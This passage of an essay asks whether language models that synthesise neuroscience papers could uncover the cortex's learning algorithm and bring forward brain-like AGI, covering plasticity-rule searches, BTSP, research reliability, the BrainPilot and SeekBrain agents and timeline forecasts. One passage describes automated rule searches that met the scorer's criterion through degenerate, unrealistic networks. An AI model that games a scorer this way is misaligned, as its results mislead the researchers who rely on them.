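In the opposite order, $\kappa$ and $\tau_{\text{post}}$ take the place of $\gamma$ and $\tau_{\text{pre}}$. Either way, the experiment determines only the sum of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A rule with $\alpha = -0.5$ and $\beta = 0.3$ gives the same curve as one with $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = -0.5$.

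In a working network, the two neurons usually fire at different rates. Suppose an inhibitory neuron fires 20 times a second and the excitatory neuron it connects to fires 5 times. These two terms then change the connection's strength by $20\alpha + 5\beta$ per second, which is $-8.5$ for the first rule and $+3.5$ for the second. The first rule therefore weakens the connection and the second strengthens it, even though the measurements were perfect.

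An experimenter could separate these two rules by making each neuron fire alone. If nobody had done that experiment, a language model could not determine $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately, even if it had read every paper on paired spikes. Real synapses depend on more than six numbers, and each extra factor requires another experiment.

### Scoring by activity during learning

Another option is to record neurons while an animal learns and keep the rules that reproduce the changes in their activity. In *Memories by a thousand rules*, Confavreux, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) tried this with published recordings of responses to familiar and new stimuli, and found whole regions of rules that matched the data.

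More detailed recordings should help. *Model-based inference of synaptic plasticity rules* notes that some earlier methods used only the difference between before and after learning, and instead fits the whole course of learning. One rule might raise a connection from 0.2 to 0.8 in ten equal daily steps, and another in a single jump. The connection would end at the same strength under both rules, but daily recordings would show which path it took.

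Data on neural activity can rule out candidate learning rules. The Transmitter reports on a study of place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. The spots shift as the animal learns. A recently measured rule called behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity (BTSP) explained the shifts in CA1, one part of the hippocampus. In the neighbouring CA3, neither BTSP nor Hebbian plasticity explained them, and only an altered version of BTSP did.

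The altered version may well be right, but like the equation for visual neurons, it needs testing on data that weren't used to fit it. The changes might also come from another area. If neurons respond less to a familiar picture because the area that feeds them has changed, a score based only on those neurons' responses will favor a plasticity rule for synapses that never changed.

### Scoring by how well the network learns

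Performance seems the most natural way to score learning rules for anyone who wants AGI, but on its own it would favour backpropagation, which already trains the most capable systems. It also doesn't show whether a rule works in a way that a brain could. A rule resembling the classic timing effect solved Confavreux and colleagues' version of a task of recognising familiar stimuli. But *Meta-learning synaptic plasticity and memory addressing for continual familiarity detection* found that anti-Hebbian plasticity, which weakens a connection when both neurons are active, did better than Hebbian plasticity in another kind of network.

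When Confavreux and colleagues allowed more complicated rules, the search found networks that did the task in bizarre ways. Most neurons were either silent or fired in rigid patterns at unrealistic rates. Connections between excitatory neurons mostly fell to zero, and some inhibitory connections flipped between zero and their maximum within milliseconds. These networks still met the scorer's criterion, which was different responses to familiar and new stimuli. The researchers had to revise the scorer by hand and start the search again. The search on the simulated zebrafish took the same sort of shortcut.

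### Combining the scorers

Using all three scorers should be better than using one, because each can reject some rules that the others accept. How much better depends on whether they catch different mistakes. None of the 10,000 random rules passed the stability tests, so the true share of rules that pass is very probably below 1 in 3,000. If 95% of the stable rules then pass a test of simple memory (an invented figure, though probably not far off), that test removes only one in twenty of the remaining rules.

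Interventions are likely to provide further evidence for telling candidate rules apart. In *Knocking out co-active plasticity rules in neural networks*, Harrington, Confavreux and colleagues switch off plasticity in one type of connection in a simulated network. Two sets of rules that behave alike when complete may fail in different ways when one rule is removed, and experimenters could look for the same difference in an animal.

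More tests also create more chances to reject the correct rule. The searches in spiking networks left out chemical signals such as dopamine, so a correct rule that depends on dopamine would have failed. A rule that relies on a slow process to limit the strength of connections over hours or days would also have failed, because the simulations didn't run that long. Using the scores to rank candidates would therefore be safer than discarding every rule that fails a single test.

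A demanding test of learning would probably separate the candidates best, but it would require far more simulation. The 2023 search ran 200,000 simulations of two minutes each. The same amount of simulation would give a single candidate about nine months of experience, in a network of only 5,120 neurons. If the differences between good and bad rules take that long to appear, a language model that writes candidates faster won't speed up the search much. Researchers would gain more from a way to predict, after a few simulated minutes, which candidates will eventually learn well.

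## Whether the neuroscience literature contains enough to fix the algorithm

Any search for the cortical learning algorithm needs facts that distinguish good candidates from bad ones, and the proposal to find the algorithm in the literature assumes that neuroscientists have already published those facts. Each fact may be published but unconnected to the others, as the two halves of Swanson's argument about fish oil were. It may be published but too unreliable or ambiguous to use. Or nobody may have measured it, which was the sceptic's original objection.

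Language models can clearly help when the relevant facts have been published but not connected. Luo and colleagues open their BrainBench paper by noting that potentially disruptive findings go unnoticed among so many articles. We can get a rough idea of how much the literature lacks altogether by taking discoveries about learning that came from new experiments and asking how much of each a careful reader could have worked out beforehand.

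### A learning rule that spans seconds

Neuroscientists discovered behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity (BTSP), the rule that explained the shifting place cells in CA1, in the hippocampus, where they had first observed synaptic plasticity and have studied it most intensively. Even so, Bittner, Milstein and colleagues wrote in *Behavioral time scale synaptic plasticity underlies CA1 place fields* (2017) that the plasticity rules shaping hippocampal activity were still unknown.

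Researchers recorded the voltage inside single CA1 neurons while mice ran laps on a treadmill. At first, none of these neurons fired at any particular place. Each then had a plateau potential, a long, calcium-driven electrical event in the dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs. The plateau occurred naturally in 7 neurons, and the researchers triggered it in 20. Afterwards, each neuron fired around one place on the track, in some cases after a single plateau. On average, its voltage began to rise 3.8 seconds before the mouse reached the point where the plateau had occurred. Inputs active on that earlier stretch of track had evidently become stronger, although the neuron had not been firing there.

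The mouse's speed provided a check, because a rule that covers a fixed stretch of time covers more track when the mouse runs faster. The region of raised voltage was wider if the mouse had run faster during the plateau laps, by about 2.5 centimetres for every extra centimetre per second. A mouse running at 40 centimetres per second instead of 20 would get a region about 50 centimetres wider. If the rule covered only 50 milliseconds, the difference would be one centimetre.

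Bittner and colleagues then stimulated the inputs to CA1 neurons in slices of hippocampus and triggered a plateau before, during or after the stimulation. Five pairings at zero delay roughly tripled the strength of the connection. Combining this with the time constants they measured gives, approximately,

$$\frac{w_{\text{after}}}{w_{\text{before}}} \approx 1 + 2.1\,e^{-|\Delta|/\tau}$$

where $\Delta$ is the delay and $\tau$ is 1.31 seconds if the input comes before the plateau and 0.69 seconds if it comes after. An input two seconds before the plateau becomes about 46% stronger, and one two seconds after it about 12% stronger. With the 20-millisecond time constant of a typical timing rule, the exponential would be $e^{-100}$, which is effectively zero.

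A reader could have anticipated part of this. Theorists had long wanted a rule that connects events seconds apart, and Bittner and colleagues cite proposals going back to 1943. *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations*, a later paper on BTSP, cites work from 1997 onwards on eligibility traces, the fading readiness to change in the dopamine rule discussed earlier. Bittner's group had also reported in 2015 that plateau potentials could create place fields. By 2016, someone who combined this work might well have proposed that a plateau turns an eligibility trace into a lasting change.

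But that person would have had little reason to rank the idea above its rivals, since nobody had reported such plasticity in CA1 neurons or any cortical cell type. They would probably have got some details wrong, too. In the usual scheme, the trace forms only if the receiving neuron is active, which BTSP doesn't require. The dopamine rule strengthens only synapses that were active before the signal, while BTSP also strengthens inputs that arrive after it.

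The 2017 paper didn't contain the whole rule either. *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity* reported in 2021 that BTSP strengthens weak synapses but can also weaken ones that are already strong. A program based on the 2017 description would have left out the part that stops synapses from strengthening indefinitely. Other laboratories have since tested BTSP with different methods. In *All-optical physiology resolves a synaptic basis for behavioral timescale plasticity*, Fan, Kim and colleagues (2023) used light to activate single CA1 neurons at chosen places and found that the neurons then represented those places stably.

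### Two rules in one neuron

More recently, Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025), in *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, studied pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. These have apical dendrites, which reach towards the brain's surface, and basal dendrites, which branch out near the cell body. While mice learned over two weeks to press a lever for water when they heard a tone, the researchers tracked individual synapses in the upper layers of the motor cortex. One sensor showed when the chemical signal glutamate reached a synapse, and another showed calcium activity in the receiving neuron (Dolan, 2025, *Different parts of the same neuron learn in different ways, study finds*).

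Apical synapses tended to strengthen when they were active at the same time as nearby synapses. Basal synapses tended to strengthen when their activity coincided with the neuron's firing, as Hebb's rule predicts. When the researchers blocked the firing, the basal synapses strengthened less, but the apical ones were unaffected. The study covers one type of neuron in one area of the mouse brain, so it isn't known how general the pattern is.

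The result surprised the researchers, according to UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns*. Someone who had read widely might have been less surprised, because several earlier papers pointed towards the apical half of it:

- Cichon and Gan (2015), in *Branch-specific dendritic Ca2+ spikes cause persistent synaptic plasticity*, found that learning different movements produced calcium spikes in different apical branches of deeper motor-cortex neurons, with lasting effects on the synapses.
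- In a 2017 simulation, *Modeling somatic and dendritic spike mediated plasticity*, a large local voltage was enough to strengthen a synapse even if the neuron didn't fire.
- Godenzini, Shai and Palmer (2022), in *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity*, taught mice to fear a sound and found that responses to it grew in the apical branches but not in the basal ones.
- World Wide's *Apical Dendrites* carries the abstract of an earlier motor-learning study in which clusters of apical synapses strengthened in the first sessions.

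By 2024, a good reader could have guessed that apical synapses strengthen through local cooperation. It would have been harder to predict that basal synapses differ, because the 2017 simulation explored local strengthening on basal dendrites and gave some reason to expect the same behaviour there. *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens*, a 2023 review, also notes that plasticity rules are mostly known at the scale of a whole pathway, and an average over a pathway can easily hide a difference between two parts of the same neuron.

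It's also possible that the neuron has only one rule, which has different effects in different places. Suppose a synapse changes according to the local rise in voltage:

$$\Delta w = \eta\,x\,\max(0,\;V-\theta)$$

Here $x$ is the activity of the input, $V$ is the rise in voltage at the synapse, and $\theta$ is a threshold, say 20 millivolts. Imagine that the sources of voltage have these effects (the numbers are invented):

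| Source of voltage | Basal branch | Apical branch |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron's own firing | 60 mV | 10 mV |
| Activity at nearby synapses | 8 mV | 25 mV |

The basal synapse strengthens only if the neuron fires, while the apical one needs active neighbours. Blocking the neuron's firing therefore stops the basal synapse from strengthening but doesn't affect an apical synapse whose neighbours are active. Wright and colleagues found roughly this pattern, but here a single formula produces it.

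A more detailed voltage rule has explained a similar puzzle in real measurements. In slices of rat cortex, synapses near the cell body strengthened when input came 10 milliseconds before a burst of firing and weakened when it came 10 milliseconds after. Synapses far from the cell body did the opposite. *Dendritic Voltage Recordings Explain Paradoxical Synaptic Plasticity* reproduced both patterns with one set of parameters. If a rule of this kind also accounts for the 2025 results, an algorithm would need only one rule and a description of how voltage spreads through the dendrites, and much of that was already published.

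### How far to trust a published result

Katherine Button and colleagues raised the best-known doubts about the reliability of neuroscience in *Power failure* (2013). They estimated that the median statistical power, the probability that a study will detect a real effect, was 21% across 49 meta-analyses, which pool studies of the same question. Studies with low power miss real effects. Their positive results are also less trustworthy, because a larger share are false and the true ones tend to be exaggerated.

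If $R$ is the odds that a tested effect is real, and $\alpha$ is the rate of false positives when it isn't, the share of positive results that are true is

$$\frac{\text{power}\times R}{\text{power}\times R+\alpha}$$

as *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* explains. Suppose one tested idea in five is right, so $R = 0.25$, and $\alpha = 0.05$. With 80% power, 80% of the positive results are true. With 21% power, only 51% are.

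However, we can infer little about the cortex from the 21% figure. In *Power-up*, Nord, Valton and colleagues (2017) reanalysed the 730 individual studies in the same meta-analyses and found medians of 11% for studies linking candidate genes to a trait, 20% for treatment trials, 32% for brain imaging, 47% for neurochemistry and 50% for psychology. They had no separate category for recordings from cortical circuits. Experiments on single synapses may also need far fewer observations, because the effects can be very large. In Bittner and colleagues' slices, the threefold strengthening at zero delay came from only four neurons, but the standard error was about 0.1.

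Circuit recordings have a different problem, which is that neurons from the same animal aren't independent. If a laboratory records $n$ neurons, $m$ from each animal, and the correlation between neurons from the same animal is $\rho$, the effective number of observations is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If measurements from neurons in the same mouse have a correlation of 0.3, 100 neurons from five mice provide about as much information as 15 independent observations. An analysis that treats them as 100 independent observations will greatly understate the uncertainty, and a language model that reads only the paper's summary may miss the error.

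*Questionable Research Practices* recommends registered reports for preclinical neuroscience. In a registered report, the journal reviews the study plan and agrees, before anyone knows the result, to publish the paper. This should make future papers more reliable, but the proposal to find the algorithm in the literature relies mostly on papers that already exist.

### What the papers leave out

Papers leave out some of the information needed to interpret an experiment. The Transmitter's *AI can't solve the brain without data that fit together* gives the example of a small voltage that arises where the fluid in a recording electrode meets the fluid around the cell. If researchers don't correct for it, their readings are off by 10 to 15 millivolts. Laboratories follow different conventions for this correction and often don't report which one they used. Someone who combines a plasticity threshold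 from one laboratory with dendritic voltages from another could easily conclude that a synapse should strengthen when it shouldn't.

The same essay also describes a more encouraging result from Shreejoy Tripathy and colleagues, who worked out how differences in method had affected measurements in thousands of published reports. Adjusting for those differences raised the accuracy of sorting new recordings into known neuron types from 48% to 81%. Language models could do more of this work, at least for conditions that papers state or that can be inferred from the numbers. The essay is by the founder of a company that developed a research-data platform, who has a commercial interest in the problem, but the electrode example is convincing regardless.

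Papers also omit most of the data. A doctoral student who recorded the visual parts of rats' brains wrote in Nautilus that the dataset was 48 terabytes and the written account was fewer than two dozen pages. Most of that data may be of no further use, but papers include only what the researchers thought to look for, which is why earlier ones left out the sharp peaks that Harris's laboratory found. The Transmitter's *Accepting the bitter lesson and embracing the brain’s complexity* says too much neural data stays on individual laboratories' hard drives. For questions like the one Harris asked, access to those drives would probably help more than a better reader of papers.

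Unpublished null results are harder to assess, because they usually leave no public record. Suppose 20 laboratories test whether a chemical changes plasticity, and it has no effect. At the usual significance threshold of 0.05, on average one of them will find an effect by chance. If only that laboratory publishes, even a perfect reader of the literature would be misled. An experienced neuroscientist might do better, having heard about the failures from colleagues.

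### The case that enough is already in print

None of this proves that the literature is too poor to work with, because many weak findings can add up to strong evidence. Suppose two candidate algorithms make opposite predictions about 100 experiments, and each published result favours the correct one with a probability of only 60%. Each result multiplies the odds of the algorithm it favours by $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$. Typically, 60 results favour the correct algorithm and 40 favour the other, so the combined odds are

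$$1.5^{60-40} \approx 3{,}300 \text{ to } 1$$

This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If the papers fall into ten groups of ten, and the papers in each group share an error because they used the same preparation, there are only ten independent results. A typical split of six to four then gives odds of 2.25 to 1. A language model that counted every paper as a separate result would produce odds that are far too high.

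Ebner, Clopath and colleagues (2019) have already used this approach on a small scale. In *Unifying Long-Term Plasticity Rules for Excitatory Synapses by Modeling Dendrites*, they fitted one plasticity rule to many published experiments, using a model of a cortical neuron with realistic dendrites. As with the paired-spike measurements, many rules would fit any one of these experiments, but far fewer fit all of them.

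An algorithm may also need few of the biological details. Bittner and colleagues describe BTSP as a plausible biological implementation of rules that theorists had already proposed in neuroscience and machine learning, and one of the papers they cite is from 1981. An engineer in 1981 who needed a network to connect events seconds apart could have used an eligibility trace without knowing anything about plateau potentials. So an engineer may not need some of the facts missing from the literature, but it is hard to know which ones until the algorithm works.

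The best argument for the proposal is probably that most published learning rules have never been tested at scale. Theorists usually demonstrate a new rule on a small network, and such tests can miss a lot. Backpropagation was well known by the late 1980s, but it took much faster chips and much larger datasets to show what it could do. The Transmitter reports that coding agents now let neuroscientists specify a model in hours instead of months, so a laboratory could implement hundreds of published proposals and compare them on the same tasks. This could succeed even if the published facts don't single out the right algorithm, as long as some published idea, or a combination of several, is good enough. But most of the evidence would then come from the tests, which would have to be demanding because many rules can pass an easy test.

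### A backtest for plasticity rules

Researchers could test the premise more directly by training a language model only on text written before a known discovery about plasticity, then asking it to rank candidate rules, including the one experimenters later found.

For BTSP, the training text should stop at the end of 2014, before Bittner's group linked plateau potentials to new place fields. The question would be how CA1 neurons connect events seconds apart. One candidate answer might be that other neurons keep a signal going until the second event, so an ordinary timing rule is enough. Another might be that the synapse keeps a trace which dopamine later makes permanent. In the correct answer, a plateau potential in the neuron's own dendrites would strengthen inputs from several seconds before and after it. The other candidates could come from theory papers published before the cut-off.

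A single success would be weak evidence, because a model that guesses at random among 20 candidates has a 15% chance of placing the correct one in its top three. A model guessing this way would have only about a 1% chance of succeeding on at least five of ten separate discoveries.

The people who write the list would know the answers, so they might describe the correct rule more carefully than the others. They could reduce this problem by writing every candidate in the same format and at about the same length. They could also test the list on a model trained without any neuroscience. If that model also picked the correct rules, the wording would be revealing them.

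The training would be harder to arrange. Luo, Sun and Love showed that a small model can learn from neuroscience papers alone, but we would learn little if such a weak model failed. A large model restricted to text from before 2015 would have much less to learn from, and its developers couldn't safely use newer models to write training examples for it.

The 2025 discovery would make a cheaper first trial. GPT-4.1's training data ends in June 2024, ten months before *Science* published the result. Researchers could give the model earlier papers and ask what blocking a neuron's firing would do to its apical and basal synapses. If each type is either affected or not, there are four possible answers, so a random guess would be right a quarter of the time. Researchers would also have to check that no conference abstract or preprint had already revealed the answer.

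BrainBench also uses results published after the models' training data ends, but asking a model to rank learning rules would also test whether it can distinguish mechanisms that predict the same direction of change.

If a model ranked the correct rules highly, that would be good evidence that the necessary facts had already been published and only needed connecting. A poor ranking could mean that the facts were missing or that the model had read them badly. To find out which, the researchers could add the key measurement to the prompt, such as how much synapses strengthened at each delay in Bittner and colleagues' slices. If the correct rule then ranked first, the literature had probably lacked that measurement.

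Researchers could ask a language model which experiment would best distinguish between its two leading candidate learning algorithms. For cortical neurons, a good answer would be to block a neuron's firing during learning and compare what happens to its apical and basal synapses.

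## How faster synthesis would change the timing of brain-like AGI

Suppose the published papers contain enough to work out the cortical learning algorithm. Language models that read better would then bring brain-like AGI forward if a lack of neuroscience is delaying it, connecting published findings is a large part of the remaining neuroscience, language models do that part much faster than people, and engineers can quickly turn the algorithm into AGI. If any of these conditions is only partly true, the models save less time.

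Nobody can deliberately copy an algorithm they don't know, so the condition about neuroscience is close to true by definition. But machine-learning researchers might arrive at the same algorithm by trying to make their software work better, in which case reading neuroscience faster wouldn't change the date of brain-like AGI. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) describes the two fields as only loosely connected, so it might take a while for anyone to notice that the algorithm matched the cortex's.

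### How much time a faster reader saves

Let $f$ be the share of the remaining time that synthesis takes, and $s$ the factor by which language models speed it up. The rest of the work takes as long as before, so the new total, as a fraction of the old one, is

$$\frac{T_{\text{new}}}{T_{\text{old}}} = (1-f) + \frac{f}{s}$$

Some illustrative values are:

| Synthesis as a share of the remaining time | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
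|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

If brain-like AGI were 20 years away without help, making synthesis ten times as fast would bring it to 14.6 years in the 30% case and 5.6 years in the 80% case. Making synthesis instant would save little more time in either case, so disagreements about dates come mostly from different estimates of $f$.

Nobody has measured $f$, and it depends heavily on what the literature contains. If the necessary facts are in print, the remaining work is mostly connecting them and testing the result in simulations, and $f$ might be close to 80%. If important measurements are missing, laboratories have to make them, and $f$ could easily be below 30%.

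The speed-up also has to include the time people spend checking. Suppose a scientist needs an hour to find and connect two results by hand. A model does it in six minutes, but the scientist takes another 20 to check the answer. The total is 26 minutes, so $s$ is about 2.3 instead of 10, and the totals rise to 0.83 and 0.55. Skipping the check would be risky, because when scientists examined the reports from Kosmos, they confirmed only 57.9% of the statements that interpreted literature and data together.

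The formula assumes that the jobs happen one after another, but laboratories often do them at the same time. If an experiment takes a year and the scientists do their reading while it runs, finishing the reading in a month doesn't get them the result any sooner.

On the other hand, the formula doesn't account for experiments that better reading may make unnecessary. Suppose the remaining time is 30% synthesis, 50% experiments and 20% engineering. Making synthesis ten times as fast cuts the total to 73% of what it was. If the models also let laboratories skip a third of the experiments, because the answer is already in print or another experiment would settle more, the total falls to 56%. Advice about which experiments to run could therefore save more than half as much time as faster reading does.

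### Why experiments may set the pace

Patrick Mineault wants AI to speed up neuroscience, but he doesn't think better reading will be enough. He is NeuroAI lead at the Amaranth Foundation and previously worked at Mila, Google and Meta, according to The Transmitter's profile *Patrick Mineault*. In his June 2026 essay *Building AI Neuroscience*, he writes that an AI agent can test an idea quickly and cheaply in code or mathematics, whereas experiments on brains and behaviour are expensive, and a few determined postdocs and graduate students may carry a single project for a decade.

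Asimov Press' *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops*, by a machine-learning engineer at a biotechnology company, makes a similar complaint about biology as a whole. It attributes some of the slowness to biologists being so used to difficult, drawn-out work that they overlook ways to make it faster. If that's right, laboratories could shorten some experiments without learning anything new about the brain.

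Mineault's remedy is to do as much of the work as possible on computers. Researchers would collect atlases and build digital twins, let AI agents study them, and then return to real animals and people to test the resulting hypotheses.

He uses "atlas" to mean a dataset so broad and detailed that it can answer many questions its makers never thought of. His examples include FlyWire, which maps the connections of a whole fly brain. The mouse recordings that Harris's laboratory used are not an atlas of this kind, but they show why this could work. They contained sharp tuning peaks that nobody had looked for, and a program search found them in 45 minutes.

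Building a brain atlas takes far longer than searching one. The MICrONS project, which recorded neurons in mouse visual cortex and then mapped the connections in the same tissue, took half a decade to build its dataset, according to The Transmitter. The fly map depended on one institute to image the brain, a US intelligence agency to pay for the mapping tools and the National Institutes of Health to fund the analysis. The Transmitter's *Solving intelligence requires new research and funding models* calls this a chance alignment and says the map almost didn't happen. Better language models would do little to shorten such delays.

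New instruments would help more directly. *Funding and Framing Impact in the Neuro Frontier* quotes Mineault on Enigma, a Stanford project building what he calls the largest atlas of brain activity ever collected. Enigma relies on a new generation of Neuropixels probes, thin electrodes that record many neurons at once. The new probes raised throughput by a factor of four. If experiments take half the remaining time and all of them became four times as fast, the total would fall to 0.63 of what it was. Making synthesis ten times as fast, when it takes 30% of the time, would reduce the total only to 0.73. But better probes can't speed up every experiment. In the study that found two plasticity rules in one neuron, the mice took two weeks to learn the task, and no instrument would have shortened that.

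### What a digital twin can and can't replace

A digital twin is a computer model trained to respond as a particular brain or brain area would. Weiler's *Building AI simulations of the human brain* describes one that Andreas Tolias and colleagues at Stanford made of the mouse visual cortex. They trained it on brain activity recorded while mice watched action movies, and it can predict how the neurons would respond to images the mice have never seen. The Transmitter reports that the training data came from about 135,000 neurons and that the model also works for new mice.

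A twin like this could save a lot of time on questions about what neurons respond to. A researcher could show it a million images overnight, pick the few that best separate two theories, and show only those to a mouse. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* argues more generally that brain emulation could let researchers run some experiments digitally before doing them in a living animal. The roadmap *NeuroAI for AI safety* proposes building twins of the sensory systems and then analyzing them to see how they work.

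Questions about learning are harder to study on a computer this way. The twin of the visual cortex predicts responses, and its weights change only when engineers train it on more recordings. Studying those changes would teach researchers about the engineers' training method but nothing about how the mouse learns. A twin that learned as a mouse does would already contain the cortical learning algorithm, or a good approximation to it. Building one would require recordings of synapses and neurons from many animals over weeks of learning, and those experiments are among the most difficult to do.

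The Transmitter essay adds that models of this type tend to predict well on familiar data and fail on data from a new laboratory, a new intervention or a question about mechanism. The same problem appeared in the simulated zebrafish, where a search got nearly perfect predictions from the wrong wiring.

*Can AI Scientists Discover Neural Mechanisms?* proposes a test of whether AI agents can use a digital twin to find neural mechanisms. The agent gets a simulated fruit fly based on a whole-brain model and a limited budget of experiments. It forms a hypothesis, runs an experiment, updates the hypothesis and repeats this until the budget runs out. The pilot version has six tasks. The limited budget is useful because choosing the right experiment matters much more when each one is expensive, as it is with real animals.

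### BrainPilot and SeekBrain

In July 2026, two groups described AI agents built for neuroscience. *BrainPilot* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a team of six agents, each a language model with its own instructions. A "principal investigator" divides the work among a librarian, an experimentalist, an engineer and a writer, and an auditor checks the numbers and references in the draft against the files the others produced. The agents can search a library of 7,233 books and papers and look up 72 methods, such as how to identify the spikes of single neurons in a recording. The library is small for a field with tens of thousands of relevant papers, and almost a third of it is psychiatry.

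Li and colleagues tested several language models, both in BrainPilot and in two general coding agents, with the library and methods switched on and off. Their own benchmark has four tasks, including finding place cells in recordings from mice and identifying sleep stages from brain waves. In 26 comparisons, the runs with and without the library and methods both produced a valid score. Switching them on raised the score in eight comparisons, lowered it in 14 and made no difference in four. There is no sign that the library and methods helped, but they may have done no harm, since a fair coin tossed 22 times would split at least that unevenly almost 30% of the time.

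Most of these scores come from a single run, and knowing more findings may not help much with the data analysis that the tasks required. Even so, the result is some evidence against expecting large gains from giving a model the neuroscience literature.

BrainPilot did better in a case study on the visual areas of the mouse brain, which anatomists rank in a hierarchy from early to late in the flow of signals. Li and colleagues gave it 58 sessions of recordings and the anatomical ranking of eight areas, and asked it to find measures of neural activity that follow the ranking. They told it not to use the study that had inspired the task. BrainPilot chose three measures and correctly predicted that later areas would respond more slowly, hold their activity for longer and respond to larger parts of the visual scene. All three measures correlated positively with the ranking (0.67, 0.48 and 0.71),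 but with only eight areas, none of the correlations was statistically significant.

In a trial run on three sessions, the response times were the reverse of what was expected, and some were implausibly long. BrainPilot traced this to noise, excluded neurons that barely responded, and ran the corrected analysis on all the data. A careful student would have done the same, but an analyst who looks for mistakes mainly when a result contradicts expectations will tend to confirm what the textbooks say. That would be a serious fault when searching for something the textbooks don't contain.

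The other system, SeekBrain, takes its methods from papers published together with their code. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekBrain*, report that it substantially outperformed other agents on BrainArena, a benchmark annotated by experts. They also used it to study how the brains of larval zebrafish represent what the fish are doing, by combining data on behaviour, neural activity and anatomy. In recordings from mice making decisions, it found what they call a shared axis of decoding strength. Roughly, if a program can work out one thing about the task or the mouse's movements from a brain region's activity, it can usually work out others from the same region.

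*Sage-A1.5* (2026), an October report on a newer agent, describes how the agent reproduced the mouse result across 201 brain regions when run inside SeekBrain. This is fairly weak confirmation, because the agent started from decoding scores that other researchers had calculated for each region and worked within the framework that had produced the original finding. Some of the pattern may also arise because some regions had more recorded neurons, which makes everything easier to decode.

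BrainPilot and SeekBrain mainly speed up data analysis, which is neither reading nor laboratory work. This favours earlier dates, because AI then shortens a larger share of the total time than $f$ alone suggests. But neither system has shown that it can propose a plasticity rule, and their results so far concern what neurons represent. Mineault expects such agents to become more autonomous as the underlying models improve, but thinks the lasting difficulty will be giving them skills specific to neuroscience. Li and colleagues also see this as a problem, since many of a laboratory's procedures and rules of thumb never appear in the papers that language models learn from.

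### From a working algorithm to AGI

If someone found the algorithm, engineers would still have to scale it up. Five years passed between the invention of the transformer and the release of ChatGPT, and *New Paradigms Won't Save You* attributes most of that time to building bigger models. AI companies now have the chips, so scaling up a new method could take much less time. On this view, any leading laboratory willing to bet on a new idea could quickly train a model the size of a human brain.

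Large laboratories probably already own enough chips to hold a simulated cortex in memory. If it has 100 trillion synapses and stores each in two bytes, it needs 200 terabytes, or 1,000 chips with 200 gigabytes each. Speed is harder to predict. Today's AI chips are designed to multiply large matrices, and they may be much less efficient at updating each synapse by a local rule. Humans need years of experience to become generally capable, and a simulation running at the speed of a real brain would too, unless it learned faster or many copies could share what they had learned.

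Byrnes has told a reader that he doesn't expect much delay from getting the cortical learning algorithm to run well on ordinary chips, because people will have done that long before the algorithm does anything impressive. He thinks a version good enough to beat language models at something important would already be very close to superintelligence. The reader, who had spent years in a laboratory that built detailed models of the cortex, disagreed. They expected a lot of experimentation, and hoped such systems would work badly for a good while before they worked well.

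Byrnes expects most of the trial and error to come before the algorithm becomes useful. If a language model finds the algorithm in the literature, more of the trial and error comes afterwards. The two views imply very different amounts of warning, but not necessarily very different dates, because timing depends on the total amount of trial and error.

### The forecasts for 2026–2028 and 2032

The supporter who expected AGI between 2026 and 2028 said it would arrive even if language models stopped improving with scale. The supporter argued that if the models of 2025 still lacked something, developers would look for it in the brain, and the models they already had would help make the search manageable.

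That situation hasn't come about. Language models have kept improving, and *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that the leading laboratories won't risk pursuing a different approach while that continues. So the forecast hasn't really been tested, and little time is left to test it. Researchers needed about six years, from 2015 to 2021, to work out the main features of a single plasticity rule, BTSP. To meet the forecast through neuroscience, researchers would have to find the whole algorithm and engineers scale it up by the end of 2028, a little over two years from now. That looks very unlikely. If AGI does arrive by then, it will almost certainly have come from language models, which wouldn't confirm the supporter's claim about the brain.

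The sceptic in the same exchange expected language models to stall and AGI to be built in about 2032 from a map of a small mammal's brain. The sceptic allowed five years for the map and up to two more for building AGI from it. AGI here meant a system that can do any cognitive task as well as a person and more cheaply.

People in the field have at least proposed a five-year timeline. *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, from the policy think tank IFP, asks the US government for $150 million over five years to map the connections in the brains of five small mammals. A project that began in January 2027 and ran on schedule would finish at the end of 2031, and the sceptic's two years would then run to the end of 2033. So 2032 is still possible on the sceptic's assumptions, but only if work on the map starts almost immediately and AGI follows within a year of its completion.

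The allowance of zero to two years is much harder to believe. The sceptic admits that scientists already have a complete map of a fly's brain and that it hasn't led to major advances in AI. The sceptic thinks a mouse would be different because mammals learn better, but also says that a fixed scan would help only somewhat to reveal how neurons learn, which was supposed to be the missing knowledge. A map shows where the synapses are at one moment, and many plasticity rules could have produced that arrangement.

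A wiring diagram of the cortex and a language model that reads the literature well would be more useful together. In the simulated zebrafish, facts about the circuit guided the search towards the right mechanism. The diagram could supply similar facts about the cortex, and the model could add what physiologists have published about each type of connection. If the diagram settled many of the open questions, the remaining synthesis would be smaller and easier to check.

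### Are models as inventive as the forward-forward algorithm?

The sceptic picked 2026 as the year to check whether language models could come up with ideas as novel as Hinton's forward-forward algorithm. The year is nearly over, but the result is hard to judge.

This test is hard to settle, partly because it measures novelty rather than success. The sceptic doesn't think the forward-forward algorithm achieved much, so the absence of a language-model rule that beats backpropagation doesn't decide the matter. The published cases are also ambiguous. DeepMind's program search found new algorithms for games like poker, and FunSearch found previously unknown mathematical constructions. In both, a language model produced something new because a scorer kept the rare good attempts. Harris's equation was new to neuroscience, but it used a function well known in other fields, and Penadés thought Co-Scientist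 was mostly connecting existing findings.

Nobody seems to have directly compared the best models of late 2026 with people at inventing brain-like learning rules. Researchers could ask a model for 20 such rules, mix them with 20 from recent papers that the model can't have seen, write them all in the same format and have experts rate their originality without knowing the source of each. It's fair to say that people have invented nearly all the brain-inspired learning rules published so far, but without such a test we can't conclude that language models are unable to.

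### The race with LLM-based AGI

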